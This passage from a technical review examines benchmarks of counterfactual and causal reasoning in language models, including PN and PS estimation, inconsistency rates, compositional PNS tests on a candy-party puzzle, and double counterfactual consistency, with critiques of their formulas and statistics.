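| Structured reasoning | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Some analysts saw no effect | 34.2 | 41.6 |

Accuracy dropped by 19 points with the expert prompt, even though the policy and the question stayed the same. With this prompt, 65 percent of the wrong answers were "no significant change", so many of the new errors were cautious ones.

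He concludes that step-by-step reasoning only partly overcomes intuition. It improved accuracy by 27 points on obvious cases and by 14 on counter-intuitive ones. But averaged over all the prompts, the models did no worse on counter-intuitive cases (69 percent correct) than on obvious ones (68 percent). Much of the difficulty came from two cases, the daycare fines (39 percent) and laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns (38 percent). The other six counter-intuitive cases averaged 79 percent. GPT-5.2 scored about 94 percent on both the full set and the counter-intuitive cases.

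The errors may also come from the wording of the question, which asked what would have happened without the fines. The correct answer is that lateness would have decreased. A model will answer "increase" if it believes fines deter lateness, but also if it knows the fines backfired and describes what they did instead of what would have happened without them. The second mistake would also explain why the models got almost a third of the obvious cases wrong, which intuition can't. Asking each model both what the policy did and what would have happened without it would help to separate the two mistakes.

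Models can also fall back on familiar facts in longer answers. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang and colleagues, who also reported the CounterBench scores far above chance, asked six frontier models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims, checked whether the text supported each causal link, and graded the answer against a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 lowest, with 52.0.

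One of the faults counted was premise drift, which means departing from the imagined situation. For example, an answer about a world without smartphones would drift if it relied on ride-hailing apps. Among answers that scored below 60, the rate of premise drift was 14.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common, at 49 to 70 percent. Since these rates leave out the better answers, they overstate how often the models make such mistakes overall. The scores measure whether an answer is coherent, not whether it is true, so they are closer to measures of internal consistency than of external validity.

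### Systematic and random flips

Random sampling would cause some flips even with the same wording. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) separated these from flips caused by rewording. They used theorems instead of causal questions, with rewordings such as "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0", and counted only theorems that a model got right in the original wording.

Each model answered each version eight times. A flip counted as systematic if at most a quarter of the answers to a reworded version were correct, and as random if between a quarter and three quarters were. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 37.5 percent of the theorems it knew, and flipped systematically on 35.4 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.8 and 10.6 percent. Most flips were therefore repeatable, though eight answers leave some room for error, since a model that tossed a coin would meet the standard for a systematic flip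 on 14 percent of rewordings.

Few causal experiments allow the same distinction. In one clear case of a systematic flip, GPT-5.2 always answered a CLadder question correctly with the word "hard" in it and almost always incorrectly without it. The errors in the policy cases also appear mostly repeatable, because taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the eight counter-intuitive cases only from 69 to 72 percent.

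The flip on the freckles question, by contrast, is random by the standard of Thomas and Thomas. Qwen2.5-14B gave yes a probability of only 52.7 percent, so with sampling it would have answered no almost half the time. Sampling didn't cause the flip itself, because Yu and Zhou always took the model's most probable answer. The renaming removed the model's confidence without leading it to the opposite conclusion. The other two examples that Yu and Zhou print follow the same pattern, with probabilities of 54.7 percent each.

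Repeated sampling can't reveal whether the rewording itself is faulty. Thomas and Thomas used GPT-4o to write their rewordings, and 7 of the 15 they audited in one category were wrong, for example because "if and only if" had replaced a claim that holds in only one direction. Models were correct to reject these versions. To find such errors with little work, Thomas and Thomas looked for rewordings that most models failed after passing the original. On MathCheck, a published benchmark, this exposed 4 faulty rewordings in 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

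The same check might have caught the freckles question. But it would also flag a sound question on which most models repeat the same misconception, so a person still has to read each flagged item before discarding it.

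## Necessity and sufficiency estimated from yes-or-no answers

Early language models did badly on questions that asked directly about probabilities of causation. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 scored highest but correctly answered only 14.5 percent of the questions about the probability of necessity (PN) and 12.6 percent of those about the probability of sufficiency (PS). In *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), González and Nori estimated PN and PS indirectly. They asked models yes-or-no questions about hundreds of cases, first as the cases really are and then with one fact changed, and calculated the PN and PS implied by the answers.

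### Divisibility by 6

The main example uses the whole numbers from 1 to 400. The cause X is being divisible by 3, the effect Y is being divisible by 6, and the supplied rule is that a number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. A direct question is, for example, whether 6 divides 10. The counterfactual question is whether 6 would divide 10 if 10 also had 3 as a prime factor. For a number already divisible by 3, the counterfactual question is whether 6 would divide it without that factor.

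| | Numbers | Divisible by 6 | Divisible by 6 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 3 | 133 | 66 | 0 |
| Not divisible by 3 | 267 | 0 | 134 |

None of the 66 multiples of 6 would still be divisible by 6 without the factor 3, so PN is 1. Of the 267 numbers not divisible by 3, the 134 even ones would become divisible by 6 with the factor 3, so PS is 134/267, or 0.50.

González and Nori got these values from formulas by Tian and Pearl, which assume monotonicity:

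PN = [P(Y=1) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))] / P(X=1, Y=1)

PS = [P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1)] / P(X=0, Y=0)

If no number were divisible by 3, none would be divisible by 6. If every number were divisible by 3, the 200 even numbers would be divisible by 6. With these counts, PN is (66 − 0)/66 = 1 and PS is (200 − 66)/267 ≈ 0.50, the same values as before.

GPT-4's answers implied a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. If its direct answers were all correct, one extra yes in each calculation would produce values close to these, since 65/66 is 0.985 and 135/267 is 0.506.

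On the numbers from 1 to 50, GPT-3.5 answered the direct questions almost perfectly but got more than 25 percent of the counterfactual ones wrong. If the counterfactual questions also reversed whether each number was divisible by 3, always answering no would have been wrong 34 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5 may not have done much better than that.

### Where the formulas go wrong

Researchers need such formulas when they cannot see the same case both with and without the cause. But a language model that answers both questions about every number gives both outcomes, so a researcher can count cases instead, as in the table.

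Counting would also have changed one of González and Nori's arguments. To show that PN detects problems that a simple error rate misses, they reversed a random 5 percent of the correct counterfactual answers. The estimated PN fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. When they reversed 20 percent, it became negative.

This sensitivity comes from the formula, not from necessity itself. If 5 percent of the answers about the 66 multiples of 6 are wrong, a direct count gives a PN of about 0.95. The formula instead uses the rate of yes answers among numbers in general, where a 5 percent error equals 20 extra yes answers in 400. That gives (66 − 20)/66, or 0.70. With 20 percent errors, the formula gives (66 − 80)/66, or −0.21, while a direct count gives about 0.80.

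The second problem, about even sums, shows a more serious fault. Three numbers M, N and T each range from 1 to 8, and the question is how M being even affects whether their sum is even. Switching M between even and odd while N and T stay fixed always switches whether the sum is even, so PN and PS are both 1 by definition. Monotonicity fails, as it did with the reversing drug. Half of the sums are even whether M is even or odd, so both formulas give 0.

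González and Nori describe using the formulas to compute both the true values and the models' values. If they did so here, they compared the models with the wrong target. They report that GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, had an accurate PN on this problem but a much less accurate PS. A model that answered yes almost every time would produce this pattern. Its PN would be close to 0, because changing M would hardly change its answers, and its PS would be erratic, because the formula would divide by the tiny share of cases in which it answered no.

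In the third problem, Rafa, Lara and Emma share 20 candies at a party. The cause is that Lara and Emma get the same number, and the effect is that the party is happy. In the main text, the party is happy if all three get the same number, which is impossible with 20 candies, or if Lara and Emma get the same nonzero number and Rafa gets more. In the prompt, the first condition is instead that everyone gets at least two. If Lara gets 5, Emma 3 and Rafa 12, the party is happy by the prompt's rule but not by the main text's. The counterfactual prompt also asks the model to imagine what the guests "think" about the numbers, which need not change the numbers.

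Only GPT-4's estimates for divisibility overlapped the true values. González and Nori take the other results as signs of generally weak reasoning. The faults in the two harder problems make those results difficult to interpret, so the gap between GPT-3.5's direct and counterfactual answers is better evidence of weak reasoning.

### Errors that cancel out

A correctly calculated PN or PS can still hide mistakes, because it is an average. Suppose two language models answer the counterfactual question about four numbers that are not divisible by 3.

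| If it were divisible by 3, would 6 divide it? | Correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | no |
| Implied PS | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cases misjudged | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Model B is wrong every time, yet its PS is perfect.

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore judges each case separately. A model's direct and counterfactual answers about a case imply one of three verdicts on necessity: the cause was necessary, it was not necessary, or the question does not arise because the cause or the effect was absent. The necessity inconsistency rate is the share of cases in which this verdict differs from the correct one. The sufficiency inconsistency rate is calculated the same way, except that the question of sufficiency arises only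 when both the cause and the effect are absent.

Two more rates cover cases where the cause occurred without the effect or the effect without the cause. The main score is the average of all four rates.

Each rate is a share of all cases, including those in which the question does not arise, which makes the rates hard to compare. A model that got every direct question about divisibility right and every counterfactual one wrong would have a necessity inconsistency rate of 16.5 percent, because 66 of the 400 numbers are multiples of 6, and a sufficiency inconsistency rate of 67 percent. In one of the mathematics problems that Hüyük and colleagues use, the cause is never present, so two of the four rates are zero for every model. The untrained model's other two rates were 61.5 and 48.2 percent, but the two zeros lowered its average to 27.4 percent.

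The rates also depend on whether the direct and counterfactual errors fall on the same cases. If a model makes 10 errors of each kind in 100 cases, it misjudges at most 10 cases when the errors coincide and up to 20 when they don't. Hüyük and colleagues call a model causally consistent when its errors coincide, even though both of its answers about those cases are wrong.

### Training on counterfactual answers

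To reduce these rates, Hüyük and colleagues further trained Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They started with a puzzle about party guests. Training on only direct or only counterfactual questions improved the answers to that type of question, but not the sufficiency inconsistency rate. This makes sense, because a verdict on sufficiency can depend on both answers.

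They then trained the model on both direct and counterfactual questions. One version of the training showed it correct answers. Another had it answer one question of each kind in the same conversation, and favoured pairs of answers that together gave the correct results for necessity and sufficiency.

The researchers tested these methods on problems about breast cancer treatment, power line faults and school mathematics. The table shows average inconsistency relative to the untrained model, so 0.50 means training halved it and anything above 1 means training increased it.

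| Relationship in training → in the test | Direct questions only | Direct and counterfactual | Paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Same cause, different effect | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Same effect, different cause | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| A→B and B→C → A→C | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| A→C and A→B → B→C | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A→C and B→C → A→B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

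The first two columns of results come from training on correct answers. When this training included counterfactual questions, it cut inconsistency by more than half on the relationship it covered, though the improvement varied widely between problems. The average inconsistency rate fell from 17.1 to 0.8 percent for breast cancer treatment and from 14.5 to 2.3 percent for power lines, but only from 31.5 to 27.3 percent for one relationship in the mathematics problem.

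Training on how a cause affects one outcome did not help the model with that cause's effect on another. Training on paired answers raised the average inconsistency rate from 17.1 to 42.5 percent in the breast cancer problem and from 14.5 to 15.9 percent in the power-line problem, the only two problems in this comparison. The model may have learned what to answer when a particular cause changes, and then given the same answer about an outcome that follows a different rule.

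Training on direct questions alone achieved most of the improvement on a new cause of the same effect. Hüyük and colleagues point out that the direct question about the effect stays the same whichever cause is under study, so better recall could explain the improvement. Counterfactual training helped more when the model had to combine A→B and B→C. It helped little or not at all when the model had to work out A→B from the other two relationships, unless the training used paired answers.

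Training on paired answers was the only method aimed directly at the inconsistency rates, but it gave the best result in only two of the six rows, and by only 0.02 in one of them. The main benefit therefore seems to come from including counterfactual questions in training at all.

### School mathematics problems

Hüyük and colleagues wrote their counterfactual questions by hand. *RE-IMAGINE* describes how to generate them automatically from existing tests. A language model's Python solution to a problem serves as the causal model. The generator overwrites one variable, runs the program to get the new answer, and has GPT-4o describe the change in words.

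For example, Lee mows 16 lawns at $33 each and gets three $10 tips, which comes to $558. If the effect is earning more than $540, the tips were necessary, because Lee would have earned only $528 without them. A model can get the total right and still misjudge necessity by answering yes when asked whether Lee would have earned more than $540 without the tips.

The researchers measured the necessity and sufficiency inconsistency rates on 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, did best. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models did worst, while GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell in between. The results appear only as points on a graph, and all the models are now old, so the results are more useful for ranking that generation of models than for judging current ones.

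Some of the errors may also come from flaws in the test. The researchers checked a sample of their ordinary counterfactual questions and found that 6.7 percent were unclear or had a wrong answer in the key. They do not report a comparable figure for the yes-or-no version.

*RE-IMAGINE* also contains evidence that changed premises make problems harder for reasons other than length. Most models got about 95 percent of the original problems right. They did worse on problems with an added change to the premises, even when the number of calculation steps was the same. Accuracy was lower on three-step problems with such a change than on seven-step originals.

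However, many of these changes don't require counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense. In the researchers' altered version of CLadder, a typical addition tells the language model to suppose that a probability is 25 percent instead of 8. This changes a number in the supplied causal model, so the language model can solve the new problem from the beginning, without inferring anything about a particular case from what happened in it. Accuracy on CLadder still dropped by about 20 percent, which suggests that part of the difficulty is replacing information the question has already given.

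### Why a high inconsistency rate is not a contradiction

Despite their name, the inconsistency rates measure how well a language model's answers agree with a supplied model. A language model can have very high rates without contradicting itself, because its answers cannot contradict each other when it gives only one direct and one counterfactual answer about each number.

For a number such as 10, the language model answers whether 6 divides it and whether 6 would divide it if 3 were added as a factor. The four possible pairs of answers correspond to four rules: always divisible, never divisible, divisible only with the added factor, and divisible only without it. A structural causal model can treat the number as a background variable and follow a different rule for each one. Some causal model therefore fits all 800 answers about the 400 numbers, whatever those answers are, so the answers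 can be badly wrong as arithmetic without being jointly inconsistent.

The same is true of answers that imply a negative PN. González and Nori describe these as inconsistent probabilities, but a negative PN may only mean that monotonicity is false, as in the blood pressure example. If a model answers that 6 does not divide 9 but would divide it without the factor 3, its answers imply that the factor prevents divisibility. They conflict with the supplied rule but not with each other.

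One more question would make a contradiction possible. A tester could ask whether 6 would divide 12 if someone made sure that 12 was divisible by 3. Since 12 is already divisible by 3, composition requires the same answer as the direct question of whether 6 divides 12. The tester could also ask the model to estimate PN for all 400 numbers, then compare its estimate with the PN that its individual answers imply. GPT-4's low scores on direct questions about PN give some reason to expect a mismatch, although those questions were about other problems.

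### Supposing that 10 is divisible by 3

A more basic objection to the divisibility problem is that 10 could not have been divisible by 3 under any circumstances, whereas we can describe how things would have gone if a patient had not taken a drug. On one standard philosophical account, any "if" statement with an impossible condition is trivially true. "If 10 were divisible by 3, 6 would divide it" and "If 10 were divisible by 3, 6 would not divide it" would then both be true, and neither yes nor no would be a wrong answer.

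The prompt mostly solves this problem, because the model has to imagine that the number has 3 as a prime factor "while retaining all its other prime factors", and use the factors to find the answer. The prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5. Adding 3 gives a number divisible by both 2 and 3, and therefore by 6, so the answer is yes. The answer is the same whether the model adds one 3 or several. Removing 3 is equally clear, since 12 is left with only 2s as factors and is no longer divisible by 6.

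On this reading, the question is about a list of factors, and the supplied rule determines the answer. The same reading works for the even sums, where a model has to answer as if a number such as 3 were even. *RE-IMAGINE* justifies this approach in general terms. The steps of a calculation form a graph that researchers can treat as a causal model, so changing one step while leaving the others alone is an intervention, even if no real number could have the resulting properties.

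But the prompt still ends by asking whether 6 divides 10. A model that answers no may have failed to follow the rule, or it may have followed the rule and then avoided giving an answer that is false of 10. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) argues that training for factual accuracy makes models less likely to set aside stored knowledge. In its tests, GPT-5 was nearly perfect when the supposition had no bearing on the question, but that result doesn't show that GPT-5 will accept an impossible supposition.

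To separate the two explanations, the tester could ask about a number that has all the prime factors of 10 and also 3, such as 30, instead of supposing that 10 itself has another factor. If GPT-3.5 got this version right and the original wrong, its trouble would be with the impossible supposition, and its 25 percent error rate would be weak evidence of how well it grasps necessity and sufficiency.

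The objection may also apply to other work that uses arithmetic, depending on the wording. Lin and colleagues, for example, introduce counterfactuals by changing the premise of a question about whether 6 is divisible by 2. The objection does not apply to most of the later problems in this line of research, where, for example, a patient could have had a different treatment or Lee could have gone without tips.

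## Effects along a causal chain that should multiply but do not

Suppose a clinic sends people a letter inviting them to an appointment, where a nurse offers them a vaccine. 80 percent of people would attend if they got the letter but not otherwise, and 50 percent would get the vaccine if they attended but not otherwise. If the letter works only by getting people to attend, and whether a letter would persuade someone is unrelated to whether a nurse would, then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, would get the vaccine if they got the letter but not otherwise. If a language model puts these three shares at 80, 50 and 20 percent, its answers are inconsistent, whatever the true figures are.

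*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) turned this rule into a test. The test compares a language model's estimates with each other as well as with the correct values, unlike the inconsistency rates from Hüyük's earlier work.

### The product rule

Each share in the vaccine example is a PNS, the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and not without it. If every path from X to Y passes through C, then

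PNS(X,Y) = PNS(X,C) × PNS(C,Y)

The theorem also assumes that X is the only variable in the graph without a cause, that Y is the only one without an effect, that there are no hidden common causes, and that causes never prevent their effects (monotonicity). A variable such as C is called a cutpoint because removing it cuts the graph in two. If a graph has several cutpoints, the product has one factor for each section they divide the graph into.

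The proof classifies cases by how X affects C and how C affects Y. If causes never prevent their effects, X switches Y on only when X switches C on and C switches Y on. Without hidden common causes, C is equally likely to switch Y on whether or not X switches C on, so the share of cases in which X switches Y on is the product of the shares for the two links.

As worded, the theorem requires only that X never prevents Y, which is not enough. Suppose a drug always blocks an enzyme, and the enzyme always blocks recovery. The drug then cures everyone, so its PNS for recovery is 1. But the drug never produces the enzyme and the enzyme never produces recovery, so the PNS of each link is 0 and the product is also 0. The proof assumes monotonicity for every link, which rules out this case.

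The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) don't multiply in this way. By the formula that Maasch and colleagues derive, if PN is 0.5 for both links of a chain, PN for the whole chain is 0.25 when PS for the first link is 1, but 0.20 when that PS is 0.5. A tester who multiplied the PN values could therefore judge correct answers inconsistent.

### What a failed product rules out

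If a language model's estimates break the product rule, no causal model that meets all the assumptions fits them, but one that breaks an assumption might. With links of 0.8 and 0.5, the PNS of the whole chain can take the following values.

| What the causal model may contain | PNS from X to Y |
|---|---|
| Nothing that breaks the assumptions | 0.40 |
| Causes that sometimes prevent their effects | 0.40 to 0.50 |
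| Hidden common causes | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Both of these | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Both, and a path from X to Y that avoids C | 0 to 1 |

The second row gives a range because the formula has an extra term without monotonicity. X can then also switch Y on by switching C off, in cases where C was preventing Y. X could switch C off in at most 20 percent of cases, and C could prevent Y in at most 50 percent, so the term adds at most 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

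The language model could therefore estimate 0.45 for the whole chain simply because it has not assumed monotonicity. An estimate of 0.20 is harder to defend, because it fits no causal model in which X affects Y only through C.

A tester can avoid the monotonicity assumption by comparing average effects, which measure how much an intervention changes the rate of an outcome. If C has only two values and there are no hidden common causes, average effects always multiply along the chain. The drug that blocks an enzyme changes the enzyme's rate by −1, the enzyme changes the recovery rate by −1, and the product, 1, is the drug's effect on the recovery rate.

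The project page for *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* describes calculating the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) as the difference between two rates, which is the average effect. If the product of these differences along the chain does not equal the overall difference, no causal model with that graph and no hidden common causes can fit the answers, whether monotonic or not.

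### A party with eight guests

The test uses a new version of the candy party from González and Nori's experiments. There are eight guests, and each is happy with at least seven candies. All except Xinyu can also be happy because someone else is:

- Ara and Becca, if Xinyu is happy
- Celine, if Xinyu, Ara or Becca is happy
- Daphne, if Celine is happy
- Emma, if Daphne is happy
- Fox, if Daphne or Emma is happy
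- Yasmin, if Emma or Fox is happy

Xinyu's happiness can affect Yasmin's only through Celine and then Daphne, so Celine and Daphne are the cutpoints. The prompt contains these rules, the number of candies each guest gets, and a question such as whether Yasmin is happy. A counterfactual version adds that Xinyu is happy, or unhappy, regardless of the candies.

The prompt also makes the task easier than most counterfactual questions. It states every background factor, so the language model can skip abduction.

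The scoring algorithm has four steps.

1. Reduce the graph to the chain Xinyu → Celine → Daphne → Yasmin, and list every pair of guests in it. There are six pairs.
2. Estimate the PNS for each pair from the language model's yes-or-no answers, and compare it with the true value.
3. Multiply the estimates along each route from Xinyu to Yasmin that stops at Celine, at Daphne or at both. This gives three products.
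4. Compare each product with the true PNS from Xinyu to Yasmin, and then with the language model's own estimate of it.

The comparison with the model's own estimate needs no answer key. The work grows quickly, though, because each extra cutpoint doubles the number of routes, which reaches 512 in a chain with nine cutpoints.

Maasch and colleagues sort language models into four types by the two comparisons in the last step. The table gives an example of each type for a simple chain with a true PNS of 0.40.

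| Type | Estimates for the links | Product | Estimate for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-consistent | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Valid-inconsistent | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Invalid-consistent | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Invalid-inconsistent | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

An invalid-consistent model may have a coherent but wrong picture of the situation. For example, it may overestimate every effect. A test that checked only whether values were correct would not distinguish it from a model whose estimates conflict with each other.

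Correct answers about one causal model cannot contradict each other, but the valid-inconsistent type is still possible because "valid" here describes the product, and the estimate for the whole chain can be wrong. The tolerance for error also allows small inconsistencies. If estimates within 10 percent of the truth count as valid, 0.37 and 0.43 are both valid estimates of 0.40, although 0.37 is about 14 percent lower than 0.43.

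### Only o1 passed

Maasch and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, and four small Llama models, one trained for mathematics. They generated 1,000 sets of candy counts for each pair of guests. They asked one factual and one counterfactual question about each set and collected five answers to every question.

Each pair had 1,000 estimates of PNS, each calculated from one randomly chosen answer out of the five to each question. A model passed on a quantity if at least 90 percent of its 1,000 estimates were within 10 percent of the true value. Since all the estimates for a pair reuse the same 10,000 answers, they show how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question again, but not how well it would do on a different problem.

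Only o1 passed throughout. For every other model, all 1,000 estimates of the PNS from Xinyu to Yasmin were invalid. For Phi-3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, at most 3 percent of the estimates of any quantity were valid, even over shorter stretches of the chain.

GPT-4o did much better when the prompt included two worked examples. On average, more than 77 percent of its estimates for the shorter stretches and more than 95 percent of the products were valid, but its estimates for the whole chain were still never valid. Maasch and colleagues therefore call it nearly valid-inconsistent. Two of its three products met the 90 percent standard, and the third must have come close for the average to exceed 95 percent.

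GPT-4o did better on the products than on the parts, which can happen when errors in the parts offset each other. If one part is 12 percent too low and another is 12 percent too high, their product is only about 1 percent off.

The prompts probably put some models at a disadvantage. Every question ended with "Be as concise as possible", which makes a model less likely to work through seven rules in its answer. This matters less for o1, because it reasons before it answers. Both worked examples used questions about Becca, who depends directly on Xinyu, so they demonstrated a single link rather than a chain. An example that went from Xinyu to Yasmin might have helped GPT-4o more.

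### How small errors fail the whole chain

The standard for passing is also much stricter for the whole chain than for its parts. Xinyu affects Yasmin only if all seven other guests get too few candies, which rarely happens.

Maasch and colleagues state that each guest has a 70 percent chance of getting enough candy, but the counts printed in their paper suggest a lower chance. In the six sets of counts shown with the models' faulty answers, only 16 of the 48 guests get the required seven or more. At 70 percent, the PNS from Xinyu to Yasmin would be 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600, and 1,000 parties would usually include none in which Xinyu's outcome determines Yasmin's. The printed counts run from 1 to 10. If each number is equally likely, the chance of getting enough is 40 percent, and the true values are as follows.

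| Cause → effect | Guests in between | True PNS | Permitted error in 1,000 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celine → Daphne | 0 | 0.600 | 60 |
| Xinyu → Celine | 2 | 0.216 | 22 |
| Daphne → Yasmin | 2 | 0.216 | 22 |
| Xinyu → Daphne | 3 | 0.130 | 13 |
| Celine → Yasmin | 3 | 0.130 | 13 |
| Xinyu → Yasmin | 6 | 0.028 | 3 |

Suppose a model overcounts by six parties in 1,000 for every pair. Its estimates for the shorter stretches are all within 5 percent of the truth, and the three products are within 8 percent. But its estimate for the whole chain is 21 percent too high and differs from each of the products by more than 10 percent. This model would count as valid-inconsistent even though its absolute error is the same for every pair.

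A model can therefore score zero on the whole chain while getting 99 percent of the individual answers right. Llama 3 converted each written answer into a yes or no, and even a few misreadings could make a model fail. These were probably rare, though, because o1 passed with the same procedure.

The true values also complicate the finding that errors grow with distance. For most models, the average error rose steadily with the number of guests between cause and effect. For GPT-4o with worked examples, it was more than ten times as high with six guests in between as with three. But these errors are relative to the true PNS, which is 4.6 times smaller with six guests, so the same number of mistaken parties would produce a relative error 4.6 times as high. GPT-4o's absolute error therefore more than doubled, a much smaller loss of accuracy than the tenfold increase suggests.

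Chance can also make a model fail the test. With a true PNS of 0.028, a random sample of 1,000 parties contains 28 relevant cases on average, but the number typically varies by about 5 either way. The permitted error is only 3, so if the true value came from a formula and not from the same 1,000 parties, even perfect answers would fail more often than not. The project page therefore recommends large samples.

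### Where the reasoning broke down

Maasch and colleagues also read some of the models' answers to find out what went wrong. They print informative examples but don't report how common each error was.

Llama 2 sometimes got the numbers wrong. It answered that Celine was unhappy because she wanted at least 7 candies "but got only 10".

GPT-4o with worked examples sometimes missed a cause. One question asked whether Yasmin would be happy if Daphne were unhappy. Fox had 10 candies, which was enough to make him happy, and his happiness would make Yasmin happy too. GPT-4o considered only Emma and Yasmin's own candies, and answered no. When asked the question repeatedly, it made this mistake several times.

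In other cases, GPT-4o identified the right cause but drew the wrong conclusion. It wrote that Celine was happy and that only Celine could make Daphne happy, then concluded that Daphne was unhappy because she had too few candies. The mistake carried through to its conclusions about Emma, Fox and Yasmin. The contradiction is within a single answer, and a reader can see it without calculating any probabilities.

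Some answers stopped partway along the chain. When Xinyu had 10 candies, Llama 3.1 had to work out whether Daphne was happy. It concluded that neither Celine nor Daphne was happy because Celine had only 6 candies, without checking whether Xinyu had made Celine happy. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in a counterfactual case, where it treated Celine as unhappy without explanation, although Becca had enough candies to make her happy.

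Several of these errors occurred on factual questions, which involve no imagined change. The models had trouble with ordinary logic, in this case following a series of "or" rules. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of a specific difficulty with counterfactuals. A tester could separate the two problems by comparing error rates on factual and counterfactual questions that require the same number of steps.

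The printed errors also suggest why GPT-4o failed on the whole chain. In both printed cases about Xinyu and Yasmin, Xinyu was unhappy and Yasmin should have been happy anyway, but GPT-4o answered that she was not. If GPT-4o also answered correctly that Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were, each error would add a party in which Yasmin's happiness seemed to depend on Xinyu's. Three such errors in 1,000 parties would be enough for GPT-4o to fail.

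### Larger tests and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 language models. The original covers one toy problem, and Maasch and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the method, not a thorough benchmark. Its results are weak evidence about current models, especially since o1 already passed in full.

A program on the project page can generate harder problems, with larger graphs and with "and" rules as well as "or" rules. It has four themes, including one based on clinical notes, and some problems involve no numbers, so a tester can check whether failures come from poor arithmetic. In *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli tested frontier models in other synthetic causal worlds and found that performance varied widely, both between and within tasks. Their work emphasises counterfactual reasoning,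 logic and writing programs, so it does not replace a new run of the candy party test.

Longer chains would make the statistical problem worse. A chain of ten links, each with a PNS of 0.5, has an overall PNS of about 0.001. A tester would need about 100,000 parties to reduce the typical chance variation to 10 percent of that value.

Checking for contradictions one party at a time would avoid this problem. For a single set of candy counts, a tester could ask whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were unhappy, whether Yasmin would be happy if Celine were unhappy, and whether Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were unhappy. A model that answers no, no and yes contradicts itself. Its first answer implies that Celine would be unhappy if Xinyu were, and Xinyu affects Yasmin only through Celine, so the composition axiom requires the second and third answers to match.

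Maasch and colleagues generated separate candy counts for each pair of guests, so their data do not allow this check. Asking about the same party makes each contradiction certain and keeps a small error rate small however long the chain is.

### Learning the links but not the chain

In the candy party example, the prompt contains all the rules. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) instead tested whether language models can combine rules they learned in training.

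The researchers generated artificial worlds with a known causal graph and a true-or-false rule for each variable. They turned observations from these worlds into text, trained language models on it, and tested the models on simple predictions, associations and interventions. Because the worlds were artificial, the models could not rely on previously learned facts, and the researchers could precisely vary each model's training data.

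The models learned individual causal mechanisms and could handle changes in how often different situations occurred if training included some examples of the new mix. But they struggled to combine mechanisms into new causal chains, handle worlds with a different structure, and apply what they had learned in one type of task to another.

The study concludes that current language models store local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole. This fits GPT-4o's results on the party problem, where it did well on the parts but failed on the full chain. But training on individual links can sometimes improve answers about a chain, as Hüyük and colleagues found.

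The models might also fail in the synthetic worlds because they learned every rule correctly but can't recall several of them and combine them in one answer. To test this, researchers could ask a trained model to write down the relevant rules before answering about the chain. If the rules were right and the answer became right too, the model already had the information for an accurate causal model and had only failed to use it.

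The study measures accuracy, but the same worlds would also be well suited to measuring contradictions. If A affects C only through B, and a model answers correctly about each link but incorrectly about the whole chain, its answers cannot all be true in any world with that structure.

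## Undoing an intervention and asking again

If someone changes a premise of a question and then changes it back, the answer should return to what it was. Lin and colleagues turned this requirement into a test called double counterfactual consistency. A language model answers a question, changes one premise and answers again, then restores the premise and answers a third time. It passes if its first and third answers match, even if both are wrong.

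One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A shop sells 40 televisions in a week. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. How many are OLED? Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, worked through the three steps as follows.

1. **Original question.** The shop sold 10 smart TVs and 5 analogue ones, which leaves 25 OLED.
2. **Changed premise.** A promotion sells 5 more smart TVs, but total sales stay at 40. That makes 15 smart TVs and 20 OLED.
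3. **Restored premise.** The shop cancels the promotion, so the answer is 25 again.

Phi-4 wrote the two changes as well as the answers, all in one response. The prompt supplied the format and a few worked examples.

### Why the first and third answers must match

Let S be the number of smart TVs and O the number of OLED TVs, so O = 40 − 5 − S. The second question sets S to 15, and the third sets it back to 10.

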